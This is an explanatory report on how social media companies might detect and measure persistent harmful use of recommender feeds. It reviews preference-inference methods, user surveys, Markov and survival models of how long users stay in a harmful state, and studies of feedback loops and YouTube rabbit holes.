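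Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system can recover both sets of tastes from enough visits. In simulations, ranking by the recovered reflective tastes gave users as much value as the set-up allowed. Ranking by a mixture of the two sets, which stood in for engagement, gave users about half as much once the sets differed even slightly.

The method needs a great deal of data. To test how the gap between β₁ and β₂ affects accuracy, the researchers generated 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. A real person opening an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but this could group harmed users with satisfied ones, since the two may behave alike.

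A worse problem arises when impulse lasts, because the method can't separate the two tastes if their effects fade at the same speed. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly exclude long-term addictive use. A woman who has come back every night for a year has a strong, lasting tendency to return, so the method would probably give her feed a high value score. They cite evidence that value and long-run retention generally go together, so their approach may improve the average feed while giving wrong results for the users in most trouble.

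### Comparing what people choose with how they rate it

Another remedy uses ratings as well as choices. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each item an enrichment score for its real value to the user and a temptation score for its immediate pull. They assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when rating items than when choosing them.

Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a prank clip scores 3 and 9. If a user gives enrichment 30% of the weight and temptation the rest when choosing, the documentary gets 3.8 and the clip 7.2, so she watches the clip. If she gives enrichment 80% when rating, the documentary gets 6.8 and the clip 4.2. The disagreement between her choices and her ratings shows that temptation influenced what she watched.

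Recommending only worthy items would not solve the problem, because people don't watch them. One of the three researchers rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. Their method therefore also estimates what the user would otherwise be doing. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who ought to be revising for an exam.

Anwar and colleagues found that their method beat simpler ones in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Neither test measured whether anyone was better off. The researchers expect the method to work better on services like Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than on feeds, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. Ratings are also not always the more reflective signal, since users sometimes give high ratings to chatbot conversations that may be weakening their judgement.

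### Tying value to one trusted signal

Before leading the 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking, Smitha Milli tried to infer what users valued from their behaviour on the platform. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable behind every click, reply and pause. It gives this variable a meaning by tying it to one trusted action, called an anchor. The anchor was the "See less often" button on notifications recommending tweets, and the paper assumes that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

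To illustrate how an anchor works with invented numbers, suppose people press the button on 2% of unwanted notifications and never on wanted ones. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they lingered over, then 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20%, of those must have been unwanted, and the other 80% had value. The company can therefore estimate how often lingering indicates value without being told what lingering means.

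The real calculation covered more than a dozen behaviours over three days, with data on millions of users. The model started from an even chance that the user valued a notification. That chance rose to 0.65 if the user clicked on it, 0.93 if the user replied, and 0.95 if the user lingered for more than 12 seconds. In the model, a long stay in the app was good evidence of value when the notification had brought the user in from the phone's home screen (0.91), but much weaker evidence when the user was already in the app (0.64).

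These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so opening one makes them more likely to press the button for fewer. Without this effect in the model, the chance for lingering over 12 seconds was 0.25 instead of 0.95. The researchers also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose.

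Milli, Belli and Hardt checked whether the results made sense together, for example whether a "like" counted for more than a click. They did not check the results by asking users, though they recommend doing so, which leaves Narayanan's worry about lingering unanswered. People who stare at something against their better judgement may seldom press "See less often" on it, and the model would then count the staring as value. The method also scores one item at a time, so it can miss a user who has no complaint about any single video but regrets staying up until two watching them.

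### Clicks that people merely put up with

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for dissatisfaction in behaviour that services normally log as success. They define hesitation as being unsure whether something is of interest and spending effort to find out. Tolerance follows when people continue with an item for a while although they don't really want it.

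The team surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers twice, and got 5,556 and 2,879 usable responses. In the first survey, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated, or that they had wasted their time, after looking at something at length and finding it uninteresting. Seventy percent said they would eventually leave the platform if this kept happening. People can easily make such predictions without acting on them, so the team also examined logs.

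On the shopping site Taobao, a click counted as tolerance if the user didn't then buy or save the product. On the video app Kuaishou, a view counted as tolerance if the user watched a smaller share of the video than usual. On both services, users with more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active the next. The Kuaishou definition is broad, because almost everyone watches some videos for less than their own average, including people who are happy with the app.

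The researchers then changed how a large Chinese video service trained its ranking model. Previously, every click had counted as a success. They ran four one-week tests, each with 80,000 users and a comparison group of similar size. Two tests treated tolerated videos as failures and two as weak successes.

| How the model treated tolerated videos | Change in next-day return | Change in time on the platform |
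|---|---|---|
| As failures, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As failures, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As weak successes, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As weak successes, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily results varied widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% for next-day return in one test, and no single test shows a clear gain given that variation. The tests are more convincing when combined. A rough calculation that treats all 28 days as independent gives an average gain of 0.49%, with a standard error of 0.19.

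In three of the four tests, people came back more often but spent less time, so a company that judged by time spent would have rejected all three changes. The drops in time spent were only slightly smaller than the 2% fall in viewing that would result from helping all 10,000 harmed users of the invented app. Zou and colleagues did not measure satisfaction or regret in the live tests, so nobody knows whether people cut back on time they didn't want to spend.

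Tolerance is also a poor guide to compulsion. The woman in the invented app finishes most of her videos, so her log contains little tolerance. Both this method and that of Agarwal and colleagues also treat returning to the service as evidence that things are going well. Retention falls when bored or annoyed people who are able to leave eventually do so, but both methods count someone who keeps returning because they can't leave as satisfied.

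### Asking users

The direct alternative is to ask users. Internal slides from Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, describe a summer 2021 survey called BEEF (Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework). It covered 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances, and feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts. Randomly selected users each answered questions about five of these problems. The answer options distinguished problems in the past week from older ones.

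People who reported recent problems then answered questions about one of them, such as how often it had happened, how long the feeling had lasted and what they had done about it. The most common response was to block or mute the account, followed by closing Instagram. Learning which patterns of use go with bad experiences requires linking these answers to logs of sessions and time spent, which the company's researchers could do.

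In the past week, about half the respondents (51.6%) had met at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The figure would have been higher if they had been asked all 22 questions. It is weak evidence of harm, because the problems included seeing too many advertisements and the app crashing. More importantly, no question asked about lost sleep or being unable to stop, so the woman who is up until two could truthfully answer no to everything. The closest question was whether people had felt "a lack of control over what you see".

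The Neely Center at the University of Southern California runs a comparable survey from outside the industry. It asks a panel of American adults about their good and bad experiences on many services over the previous 28 days. The centre can use the answers to compare services, but it can't match them to the companies' logs.

Questions about regret address the problem more directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. In their model the difference is p/(1 − p), where p is the "moreishness" of the videos, or how hard they are to stop watching. If a user wanted five videos and watched 14, p is 0.9. They also suggest plotting satisfaction against session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the videos are probably good but moreish.

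Regret is an imperfect signal of harm. A company could eliminate it by driving all its users away. Some people say they should spend less time online because that seems the respectable answer, and a satisfied heavy user may feel a little guilty about neglected chores. People are also likely to answer differently the next morning than at two at night. A single expression of regret is therefore weak evidence of harm, but the same regret week after week from someone who is also sleeping badly is much stronger evidence.

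### Watching for attempts to stop

Some actions express an intention, which watch time does not. The most useful ones show a user trying to change something and failing.

**"Not interested" taps** are specific and easy to collect, but they concern topics rather than time spent. A tap is more worrying if the feed keeps showing the unwanted topic, and a company can test separately whether the control works. A fall in taps is ambiguous because people stop pressing a button once they conclude it does nothing.

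**Failed time limits.** Instagram tells teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day, according to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), and Meta can easily record whether they do. But a teenager who ignores this reminder may simply disagree with Meta's limit. If she sets her own limit and overrides it four nights running, that is far better evidence of a self-control problem, because she has broken her own plan. *Digital Addiction* (2022) estimates that such problems account for 31% of social media use, based partly on people's willingness to set limits of this kind.

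Repeatedly deleting and reinstalling an app suggests that the user keeps deciding to leave and can't stay away. A single deletion may mean that the user has managed to quit, or only that they needed storage space. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged. Retention figures are misleading here because each reinstallation looks like a customer won back.

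Meta treats late-night use as informative. Defending its accounts for teenagers, it told TIME that teens were "spending less time on Instagram at night". Its "sleep mode" mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., though this doesn't stop anyone who is already scrolling. Time of day alone would also flag people who work night shifts, so a better measure compares people with their own habits. For example, someone active at 2 a.m. and again at 7 a.m. on a school day has slept for five hours at most, and it matters whether that is new for them.

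Gambling companies already monitor behavioural markers of this sort. On social media, nobody has shown publicly how well most of them identify harmed users.

### Who does not answer or complain

Surveys and complaints both systematically miss some harmed users. A user in the middle of a binge is likely to dismiss a questionnaire, and one who has deleted the app never sees it. A person who blames her own lack of self-control has no reason to complain about the app, and a form for reporting a bad post has no place to say that she has been scrolling for three hours.

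Suppose the invented app surveys 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are in a harmful state. If 10% of the unharmed users reply but only 5% of the harmed ones do, the company gets 9,900 replies from unharmed users and 50 from harmed ones. Harmed users then make up 0.5% of the replies, half their true share of 1%.

Companies commonly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the groups that responded least. The correction works for whatever the logs record, such as hours of use. It fails if, among people with the same hours, the harmed ones are less willing to answer, because the satisfied heavy users who replied are then used to represent the harmed ones who didn't. Instagram's survey also didn't record the age of everyone who started it, because age was the last question and only 67.5% of respondents finished.

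Self-reported surveys are an unreliable way to count harmed users, but they are better for comparing groups, because a bias that affects two groups equally largely cancels out. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called such surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Instagram used its own survey to compare ordinary users with a holdout group, people chosen at random to keep a version without recent well-being changes. The ordinary users reported less disturbing violence but more worry about data privacy.

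### What the signals look like together

No single signal is enough. A reasonable case for concern needs evidence of harm, such as lost sleep or distress, and evidence that the user has tried and failed to stop. Relying on failed attempts alone would also flag people who break their own rules without much harm.

In the table below, "tested" means researchers have checked part of the row against data from real users, and "reasoned" means the row follows from the definitions or from a model. None of them compared all three kinds of user, so the distinction between users who have an exit and users who lack one is reasoned in every row.

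| Signal | Satisfied heavy use | Harmful use with an exit | Harmful use without an exit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time and return visits | High | High, then usually lower | High | Reasoned, from the model of Kleinberg and colleagues |
| Answers about losing control | Rarely a problem | A problem for a few weeks | A problem in survey after survey | Tested in children: high or rising scores went with more suicidal behaviour |
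| Wanted time against actual time | Close together | A gap that closes | A gap that persists | Reasoned |
| Bad experiences in the past week | Few, or minor | Some, which end after the user acts | The same ones again, despite action | Reasoned; Instagram collected the data but the slides don't test this use |
| "Not interested" taps | Occasional | Taps, after which the topic fades | Repeated taps while the topic returns, or no taps because the user has given up | Tested only for whether the inferred values were consistent |
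| Tolerated clicks and views | Some | More, then the user leaves or the feed improves | Possibly few, if the user finishes most videos | Tested as a predictor of lower activity, not of harm |
| User's own time limits | None, or kept | Set and mostly kept | Set and repeatedly overridden | Tested in part: adults offered limits cut their use; overriding is reasoned |
| Deleting the app | Rare | Deletes it and stays away | Deletes and reinstalls it repeatedly | Reasoned |
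| Late-night use | Fits the user's normal hours | A spell of short nights that ends | Short nights that keep recurring before work or school | Reasoned |

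## Defining a harmful state and measuring how long users stay in it

Once a company has chosen its signals, it must decide how bad a week has to be to count as harmful, and how many good weeks count as a recovery. These decisions can change the number of users counted as harmed even when nothing changes for the users.

Suppose the invented app counts a user as harmed in a given week if late use cut her sleep short on at least three nights and she overrode her own time limit. This definition sets a period (one week) and a threshold (three nights and an override). The company also needs an entry rule for when a stay in the harmful state begins and a recovery rule for when it ends.

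### How each choice changes the count

If the app classified each day separately, it would split one problem into many. A user with short nights on Monday, Wednesday and Friday would enter the harmful state and recover three times a week. A month is too long, because one bad week and four bad weeks could both count as one bad month. A week is a reasonable compromise for lost sleep, since most people's work and school hours repeat weekly.

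The threshold matters most for users who are close to it. A user with a 40% chance of a short night, independent of other nights, has at least three short nights in 58% of weeks and at least four in 29%. Raising the threshold from three nights to four would halve the number of weeks in which she meets it, even though her sleep hasn't changed.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule of this kind that Facebook has used. A classifier estimated how likely each video was to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. If such videos averaged more than 25% of what a user saw over a week, the company showed that user fewer of them. The period and threshold are clear, but the rule identifies heavy exposure rather than harm, so it would also apply to someone who was happy with the videos.

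Entry and recovery rules determine how many stays the company counts and how long each stay lasts. For example, a user's twelve weeks might go as follows, where H is a harmful week and C a clear one: H H C H H H C C H C C C.

| Clear weeks needed for recovery | Number of stays | Length of stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2, 3 and 1 weeks |
| 2 | 2 | 6 weeks (including one clear week) and 1 week |
| 4 | 1 | At least 9 weeks, with recovery not yet confirmed |

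If entry required two harmful weeks in a row, the one-week stay would disappear from the first two rows. Depending on the rules, then, the same twelve weeks can describe someone who recovers quickly or someone who has been in trouble for months.

Psychiatrists have faced the same choice with depression. According to *Definitions of recovery and outcomes of major depression*, a long-running American study counted patients as recovered after eight weeks with no more than one or two mild symptoms. One edition of the American diagnostic manual required six months without significant symptoms for full remission, and the next required two, so a patient who had been well for three months was in full remission only under the later edition. Researchers relied for decades on definitions that experts had agreed on in 1991. In *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse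 and recurrence*, de Zwart, Jeronimus and de Jonge (2018) reviewed the literature to see whether data supported those definitions.

A company can test its own recovery rule more easily because it has weekly records on many users. It can check how the risk of another harmful week falls as clear weeks accumulate, and set the rule where that risk levels off. It should also publish the count under a stricter and a looser rule.

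### Two apps with the same weekly count

The simplest model of persistence has two states, harmed and not harmed. Each week, a user who is not in the harmful state enters it with probability *a*, and a user who is in it leaves with probability *b*. If *p* is the share of users in the state, the share entering each week is a(1 − p) and the share leaving is bp. The count stops changing when these are equal, which gives:

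share in the state = a/(a + b)

A stay lasts exactly n weeks if the user remains n − 1 times and then leaves, which has probability (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹b. Averaging over all possible lengths gives:

mean stay = 1/b weeks

Here are two versions of the invented app, each with a million users.

| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of entering (a) | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Weekly chance of leaving (b) | 0.099 | 0.495 |
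| Share in the state in any week | 1% | 1% |
| Users entering each week | 990 | 4,950 |
| Mean stay | 10.1 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
| Of those in the state now, share still there after 12 more weeks without a break | 28.6% | 0.03% |
| Users in the state at some point in the next year | About 60,000 | About 237,000 |

A snapshot from any week shows 10,000 harmed users in both versions. The company can tell the versions apart by checking the same 10,000 people a week later, when 9,010 would still be in the state in the slow version and 5,050 in the fast one. A survey that samples new users each week can't distinguish the versions, however large it is.

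It isn't obvious which version is worse. The fast one affects about four times as many people in a year, but most of them soon recover. The slow one has more of the persistent harm that an engagement-optimised system can hide.

Snapshots also overrepresent long stays, because a long stay is more likely than a short one to include the day of the survey. In the slow version, people who enter the state stay for 10.1 weeks on average. Among those in the state on the day of the survey, the average complete stay is 2/b − 1, or 19.2 weeks. A company that interviewed only its currently harmed users would therefore overestimate the average stay by a factor of almost two.

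Errors in the weekly signal can have the opposite effect, making stays look shorter than they are. Suppose the app's rule misses a harmed user one week in ten and never flags an unharmed user. In the slow version, a flagged user then appears to leave the harmful state with a weekly probability of 0.099 + 0.901 × 0.1, or about 0.19, and the mean stay appears to be 5.3 weeks instead of 10.1. Requiring two clear weeks for recovery removes many of these false exits. Another remedy is a hidden Markov model, which estimates the unobserved true state from signals that are sometimes wrong.

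Researchers already fit two-state models to people's moods. *Bluetooth-sensed social presence is associated with immediate vigor and delayed fatigue* reports that a vigorous mood lasted 10.7 days on average (95% range 7.6 to 15.2) and a fatigued one 6.2 days (4.7 to 8.2). These averages imply that people were fatigued about 37% of the time. The same calculation would work for harm from an app if someone recorded it often enough.

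### Counting users rather than videos

Counting views of harmful videos doesn't show how many each user watched. For example, 10,000 views of extreme dieting videos could mean that 10,000 people each saw one or that 100 people each saw 100. Counting views would still be easier than tracking users' exposure, because companies already classify videos for moderation.

In *How people are harmed online*, a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, the most severe harm seemed to come from exposure that built up over time, although people found it easier to recognise harm from a single incident. Researchers interviewed 55 adults, most of whom said that something online had recently done them significant harm. Some had suffered from a single incident, such as a fraudulent advertisement. Others had been exposed over time, by constantly seeing one kind of body or by actively taking part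 in communities that promote anorexia.

The study can't show how common either route is, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with bad experiences. It also relied on those people's own views of what had harmed them. But it does show how a review of individual items could miss some of the worst cases.

The two-state model also gives misleading answers when the unit is a video. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) fitted it to what TikTok showed to sock-puppet accounts, which are test accounts that researchers or software run to see what a service shows users who behave in a given way. Each account ran for about a week. Some liked and rewatched every video they identified as gaming, followed its creator, and skipped most other videos.

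The overall mix of videos settled at about 68% gaming. The next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after a video about something else, so the previous video made almost no difference. With a 31.6% chance of leaving gaming after each gaming video, an average run was only 3.2 videos long. Judged by run length, the accounts got away from gaming every few minutes, and only a measure taken over many videos can show that the overall mix persisted.

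### The expected time to leave

If *b* were zero, the harmful state would be absorbing, meaning that nobody who entered it would ever leave. No company could establish from its records that *b* is zero. If it watched harmed users for a total of 100 user-weeks and saw nobody leave, *b* could still be as high as 3%, which would mean an average stay of about 33 weeks.

Absorbing states are more useful for calculating how long users take to recover. Treating recovery as absorbing makes the calculation stop when a user first reaches it. This works even if there are several harmful states.

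Suppose the app distinguishes mild harm from severe harm. Each week, a mildly harmed user recovers with probability 0.5, becomes severely harmed with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays the same. A severely harmed user improves to mild with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same. If M and S are the expected weeks to recovery from each state, then:

M = 1 + 0.4M + 0.1S

S = 1 + 0.1M + 0.9S

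In both equations, the 1 is the current week and the other terms add up to the expected number of weeks still to come. The solution is M = 4 and S = 14. Someone who starts with mild harm will on average spend two weeks mildly harmed and two weeks severely harmed, even though the risk of getting worse is only one in ten each week.

With more states, the same equations become t = (I − Q)⁻¹1, where Q holds the probabilities of moving among the harmful states, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and t lists the expected times to leave. The inverse, called the fundamental matrix, gives the expected time spent in each harmful state before leaving. *Absorbing random-walk centrality* (2015) sets out the general theory for networks.

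*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this theory to networks of recommended videos. It labels each video harmful or neutral and models a viewer who picks each next video at random from the recommendations, favouring those near the top. A harmful video's "segregation score" is the average number of steps this viewer would take from it to reach a neutral video. In the paper's YouTube networks with five recommendations per video, the highest score was about 590. Replacing ten recommendations cut the highest score by more than 40%.

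The score is calculated for an imagined viewer who never gets bored, searches for something else or goes to bed, and whose recommendations never change in response to what they do. A score of 590 therefore doesn't mean that anyone watches 590 harmful videos in a row. A company can use the score to find recommendations worth changing, but not to predict how many weeks a person will stay in a harmful state.

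### Survival curves, relapse and users who quit

If a company has followed enough people, it can drop the assumption that *b* is constant and plot a survival curve, which shows the share of people who entered the state and are still in it after one week, two weeks and so on. In the two-state model, where *b* is constant, the curve falls by the same proportion every week.

Some people will still be in the state when the study ends, so the company won't be able to follow everyone to recovery. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes each person for as long as their records last. For each week, it calculates the share of those still under observation who did not recover, and multiplies these shares together. This works if the people who drop out of the records would have recovered at the same rate as those who remain.

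When users delete the app, the company can no longer see whether they recover. Suppose 1,000 users enter the harmful state. Each week, 10% of those still in it recover and another 10% delete the app. After four weeks, about 410 are still in the state, 295 have recovered and 295 have left. The company's estimate of the share still harmed then depends on what it assumes about those who left.

| Assumption about users who deleted the app | Share still harmed after four weeks |
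|---|---|
| All of them recovered | 41% |
| Leave them out altogether | 58% |
| They recovered at the same rate as those who stayed | 66% |
| None of them recovered | 70% |

Companies will prefer the first row, and it is reasonable for someone who deletes the app and starts sleeping again, because that person has left the harmful state. But people who left Instagram in the deactivation experiment moved to other apps, so some of those who quit may still be staying up late with a different one. The company should contact a sample of them and ask whether they are. If it can't, it should report quitting as a separate outcome and give the whole range from 41% to 70%.

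A survival curve that ends at the first recovery also omits any later return to the harmful state. Depression researchers distinguish relapse, when symptoms return before full recovery, from recurrence, a new episode after recovery. One consensus definition puts the dividing line at six months, although *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help for recurrent depression in the primary care setting* calls this debatable for patients with short episodes.

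Even short stays in a harmful state can add up to a long time if a user keeps returning to it. If each stay lasts two weeks and four out of five lead to another, a user who enters the state will, on average, have five stays and spend ten weeks there. The two-state model would not capture this, because it gives someone who recovered last week the same chance of entering as someone who has never had a problem. Adding a third state for recently recovered users, with its own chance of re-entry, would fix that.

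### When some users leave much more slowly than others

Averaging over users who differ can create a pattern that applies to none of them. Suppose 80% of users who enter the harmful state have a constant weekly probability of 0.5 of leaving it, and the other 20% have a constant weekly probability of 0.02.

| Week | Entrants still in the state at the start of the week | Slow leavers among them | Share who leave that week |
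|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 33% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 49% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 65% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 79% | 12.2% |

The quick leavers have gone, so most of the people who remain were slow to leave from the start. An analyst who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the app makes people less likely to leave the longer they stay.

Early figures are also far too optimistic. If the first week's exit rate of 40.4% continued, only 0.2% of entrants would still be in the state after 12 weeks, but the true figure is 15.7%. The slow leavers stay for 50 weeks on average and the rest stay for two, so the slow leavers make up about 86% of the people in the state at any one time, even though they are a fifth of those who enter it.

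What a company should do depends on whether each person becomes less likely to leave the harmful state the longer they stay in it. If so, helping everyone in the first week would prevent many long stays. If instead some people are slower to leave from the start, the company would do better to identify them. The same survival curve can fit both explanations, but repeated stays can help separate them. If the difference lies in the person, people who were slow to leave once should be slow again. If long stays themselves make leaving harder, someone who comes back after a full recovery should again find it fairly easy to leave at first.

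There is evidence that real users differ in this way, though on a much longer timescale. In *The course of problematic social media use in young adolescents*, Boer, Stevens and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,419 Dutch adolescents four times between 2015 and 2019. About 40% belonged to groups whose problems with social media stayed relatively high. The largest group, 37% of the sample, used social media a lot but had persistently few problems.

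The two groups with more problems both reported low well-being, but one had low self-control and used social media heavily, while the other had poor social skills and used it an average amount, so they may need different kinds of help. "Relatively high" does not mean that 40% were in a harmful state, and surveys this far apart can't show whether someone recovered for a few months between them.

### Why a state might persist

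The probabilities *a* and *b* describe persistence without explaining it. One explanation is the habit formation seen in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. Another is that a person's interests and a recommender system's estimate of those interests reinforce each other.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a single number. The higher the number, the more likely the user is to click. For some items, clicking slightly raises the user's interest, and being shown the item without clicking slightly lowers it.

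When interest is 0, the chance of a click is 50%, and interest doesn't change on average. At 1, the chance is 73%, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. At −1, interest tends to fall, which makes the next click less likely. Small initial differences in interest can therefore become large.

A user's interest is "weakly degenerate" if it keeps reaching points further from where it began, without limit, even if it returns in between. It is "strongly degenerate" if it moves away from that point without limit and doesn't come back. Weak degeneracy resembles a recurring state and strong degeneracy an absorbing one, although both terms describe interest rather than harm.

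The researchers simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of them soon recommended only the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure. The fifth chose at random, and interests still drifted towards extremes, but far more slowly. So in this model, the drift starts in the user and the recommender controls its speed.

Showing a few items at random made matters worse when the recommender knew the user's current interests, because it helped the recommender find items with more potential to hook her. Showing more items at random slowed the drift. Combining continuous exploration with a steady supply of new items worked best, because no item then had to be shown indefinitely.

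All this depends on how people respond to repetition. Jiang and colleagues also show that if each exposure moves interest back towards a resting level, as boredom would, interest settles and there is no runaway loop. They acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, so the simulation can't show which response is more common.

Kalimeris and colleagues criticise this model for treating items as unrelated, when a real recommender learns from one cookery video that someone may like another. Their model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers. The system multiplies the two lists together to predict how likely the user is to enjoy the item, and the user's taste then shifts a little towards the prediction. With the smallest shift they simulated, a user predicted to have a 60% chance of liking a video likes it about 66% of the time. The system then raises its estimate, which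 shifts the user's taste further and raises the next estimate.

The team proved that, as long as the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, at which the system has no information about the user's tastes. From any other starting point, the process moves steadily away from it. In simulations with users who already leaned towards problematic content, such content took up a growing share of recommendations, even when it made up only 0.1% of the available content.

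The proof is sound, but it assumes that exposure strengthens existing tastes, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Both models also explain why interests narrow rather than why users are harmed. They would apply equally well to the clock enthusiast, and they explain little about someone who watches a wide variety of videos until two in the morning.

### Rabbit holes and content traps on YouTube

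*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) offers a simpler model in which tastes don't change. There are two types of video, A and B, and the system stores the last ten a user watched. If three of them were type B, it recommends type B next with probability 3/10. The user always watches what the system recommends.

A user whose last ten videos are all of one type can never see the other type, so the model has two absorbing states. The simulation had 100 users and a catalogue in which 10% of videos were type B. Over successive rounds, more and more users ended up seeing only type B or none of it.

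On average, a tenth of users end up stuck with B, which matches its share of the catalogue, so the loop doesn't favour B overall. Type B also accounts for about a tenth of viewing at both the beginning and the end, so a company that checked only the totals would not notice its users separating into two groups.

Based on the model, outsiders could also detect a rabbit hole by measuring how similar users' recommendations are. Users inside one get recommendations from a small set of videos, so their recommendations overlap more. With the simulation's settings, the expected similarity between two users is 0.5 if both are stuck with B and 0.06 if neither sees any B.

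The team then used automated viewers to collect more than 16 million real recommendations in early 2022. After the viewers had watched about three children's videos, the share of recommendations not for children fell from 94% to around 42%. In another test, the viewers watched a starting video and then let autoplay choose what came next. Those that began with a children's video almost immediately stopped getting the recommendations YouTube gives a new visitor, but only about 45% of those that began on one far-right channel had stopped getting them after two videos. The researchers suspect that YouTube may avoid autoplaying extreme material.

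This is good evidence that YouTube personalises quickly, but the measure detects specialisation, which may be harmless. A parent with a toddler, for example, probably wants more children's videos. The autoplay sessions were only five videos long, so they show how quickly someone can enter a specialised feed but not how long they stay there. Le Merrer and colleagues leave it to auditors or regulators to decide how much specialisation counts as a rabbit hole.

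The COSMOS research group at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock developed TrapIntensity, which it says identifies parts of a recommendation network that are "both easy to enter and difficult to leave". Simulated viewers start at various distances from a cluster of videos and click through the network at random. "Attraction" measures how readily they reach the cluster, and "retention" measures how strongly they tend to stay there. These correspond loosely to *a* and 1 − *b*, but they apply to clicks and videos rather than weeks and people.

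The newer version, in *Quantifying Algorithmic Entrapment in YouTube Recommendation Network* (Agarwal and Bhuiyan, 2026), adds a score for persuasion. A language model rates each video's title, description and transcript using four theories of persuasion. Across three YouTube networks, high scores came mainly from the links between videos in some cases and from persuasive content in others.

Considering the content as well as the links makes sense, since a viewer can stay in a cluster because the videos are compelling. The researchers checked the score by comparing it with engagement, and preferred weights adapted to each network because these matched engagement better. But satisfied viewers also engage, so a closer match is not evidence that the score identifies people who are stuck.

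### From simulated users to real ones

A simulation can show that a feedback loop is enough to produce a persistent state if people behave in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way. Automated viewers on a real service are more realistic because they receive real recommendations, but their behaviour is still invented. For example, few people respond to every matching video the way the TikTok accounts did.

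In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) found that real YouTube users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour. They also found that recommendations favoured videos similar to the one a user was watching. A recommendation loop can therefore exist but account for only a small part of what people watch. These findings concern political content and may not apply to dieting videos or late-night use.

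The most direct test of a loop on real users came from Facebook. For three weeks, Kalimeris and colleagues cut the ranking scores of borderline videos to a tenth of their usual value for about 37,000 users, while a comparison group of the same size kept the normal ranking. At first both groups saw about the same number of these videos, but the gap grew over time. One would expect this if seeing fewer videos leads people to respond to fewer, which leads the system to recommend fewer. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, so the change also looked good by the company's usual measures.

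The experiment did not measure whether anyone felt better. It also left out how many weeks people stayed above the threshold when nobody intervened, which Facebook could have calculated from the records it needed for its 25% rule.

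## Testing whether users can get out

How long people stay in a harmful state depends partly on whether their attempts to leave succeed. In the slow version of the invented app, a harmed user has about a 10% chance of leaving each week, as would happen if a fifth of harmed users tried an exit each week and half of them succeeded. If better exits let three quarters succeed, the weekly chance would rise to 15%. The mean stay would fall from about ten weeks to under seven, and the number of people in the state would settle at about 6,600 instead of 10,000.

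A company can list the exits it offers users without knowing how often they work. Each kind of exit needs its own test, in which people or test accounts use it and someone records what happens afterwards.

### How much control a feed allows in principle

The most generous way to test a feed is to ignore what users actually do and work out what they could achieve by playing the system perfectly. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, define maximum reachability as the highest probability of seeing a given item that a user can bring about by permitted actions:

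maximum reachability = max over permitted actions a of P(the item comes next, given a)

The permitted actions depend on the interface. They might include changing old ratings or rating the next ten recommendations.

This is an upper bound because the calculation assumes the user knows exactly how the model will respond. Real users have to guess, so they will usually do worse. If the maximum is low, nothing the user is allowed to do will bring the item up, and the fault lies in the design. If it is high, some permitted behaviour would work, but users may never find it.

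Many recommenders choose partly at random. Curmei and colleagues study the kind in which the probability of recommending an item with score s is proportional to e^(βs), so a larger β means less randomness. For example, a user might want to see a gardening video that scores 2 when nine competing videos each score 3. The table gives her chance of seeing it next if her best actions can raise its score to 4, and if they can raise it only to 2.5.

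| Randomness | Before she acts | Best case, score raised to 4 | Best case, score raised to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (β = 0) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High (β = 1) | 3.9% | 23.2% | 6.3% |
| Low (β = 4) | 0.2% | 85.8% | 1.5% |

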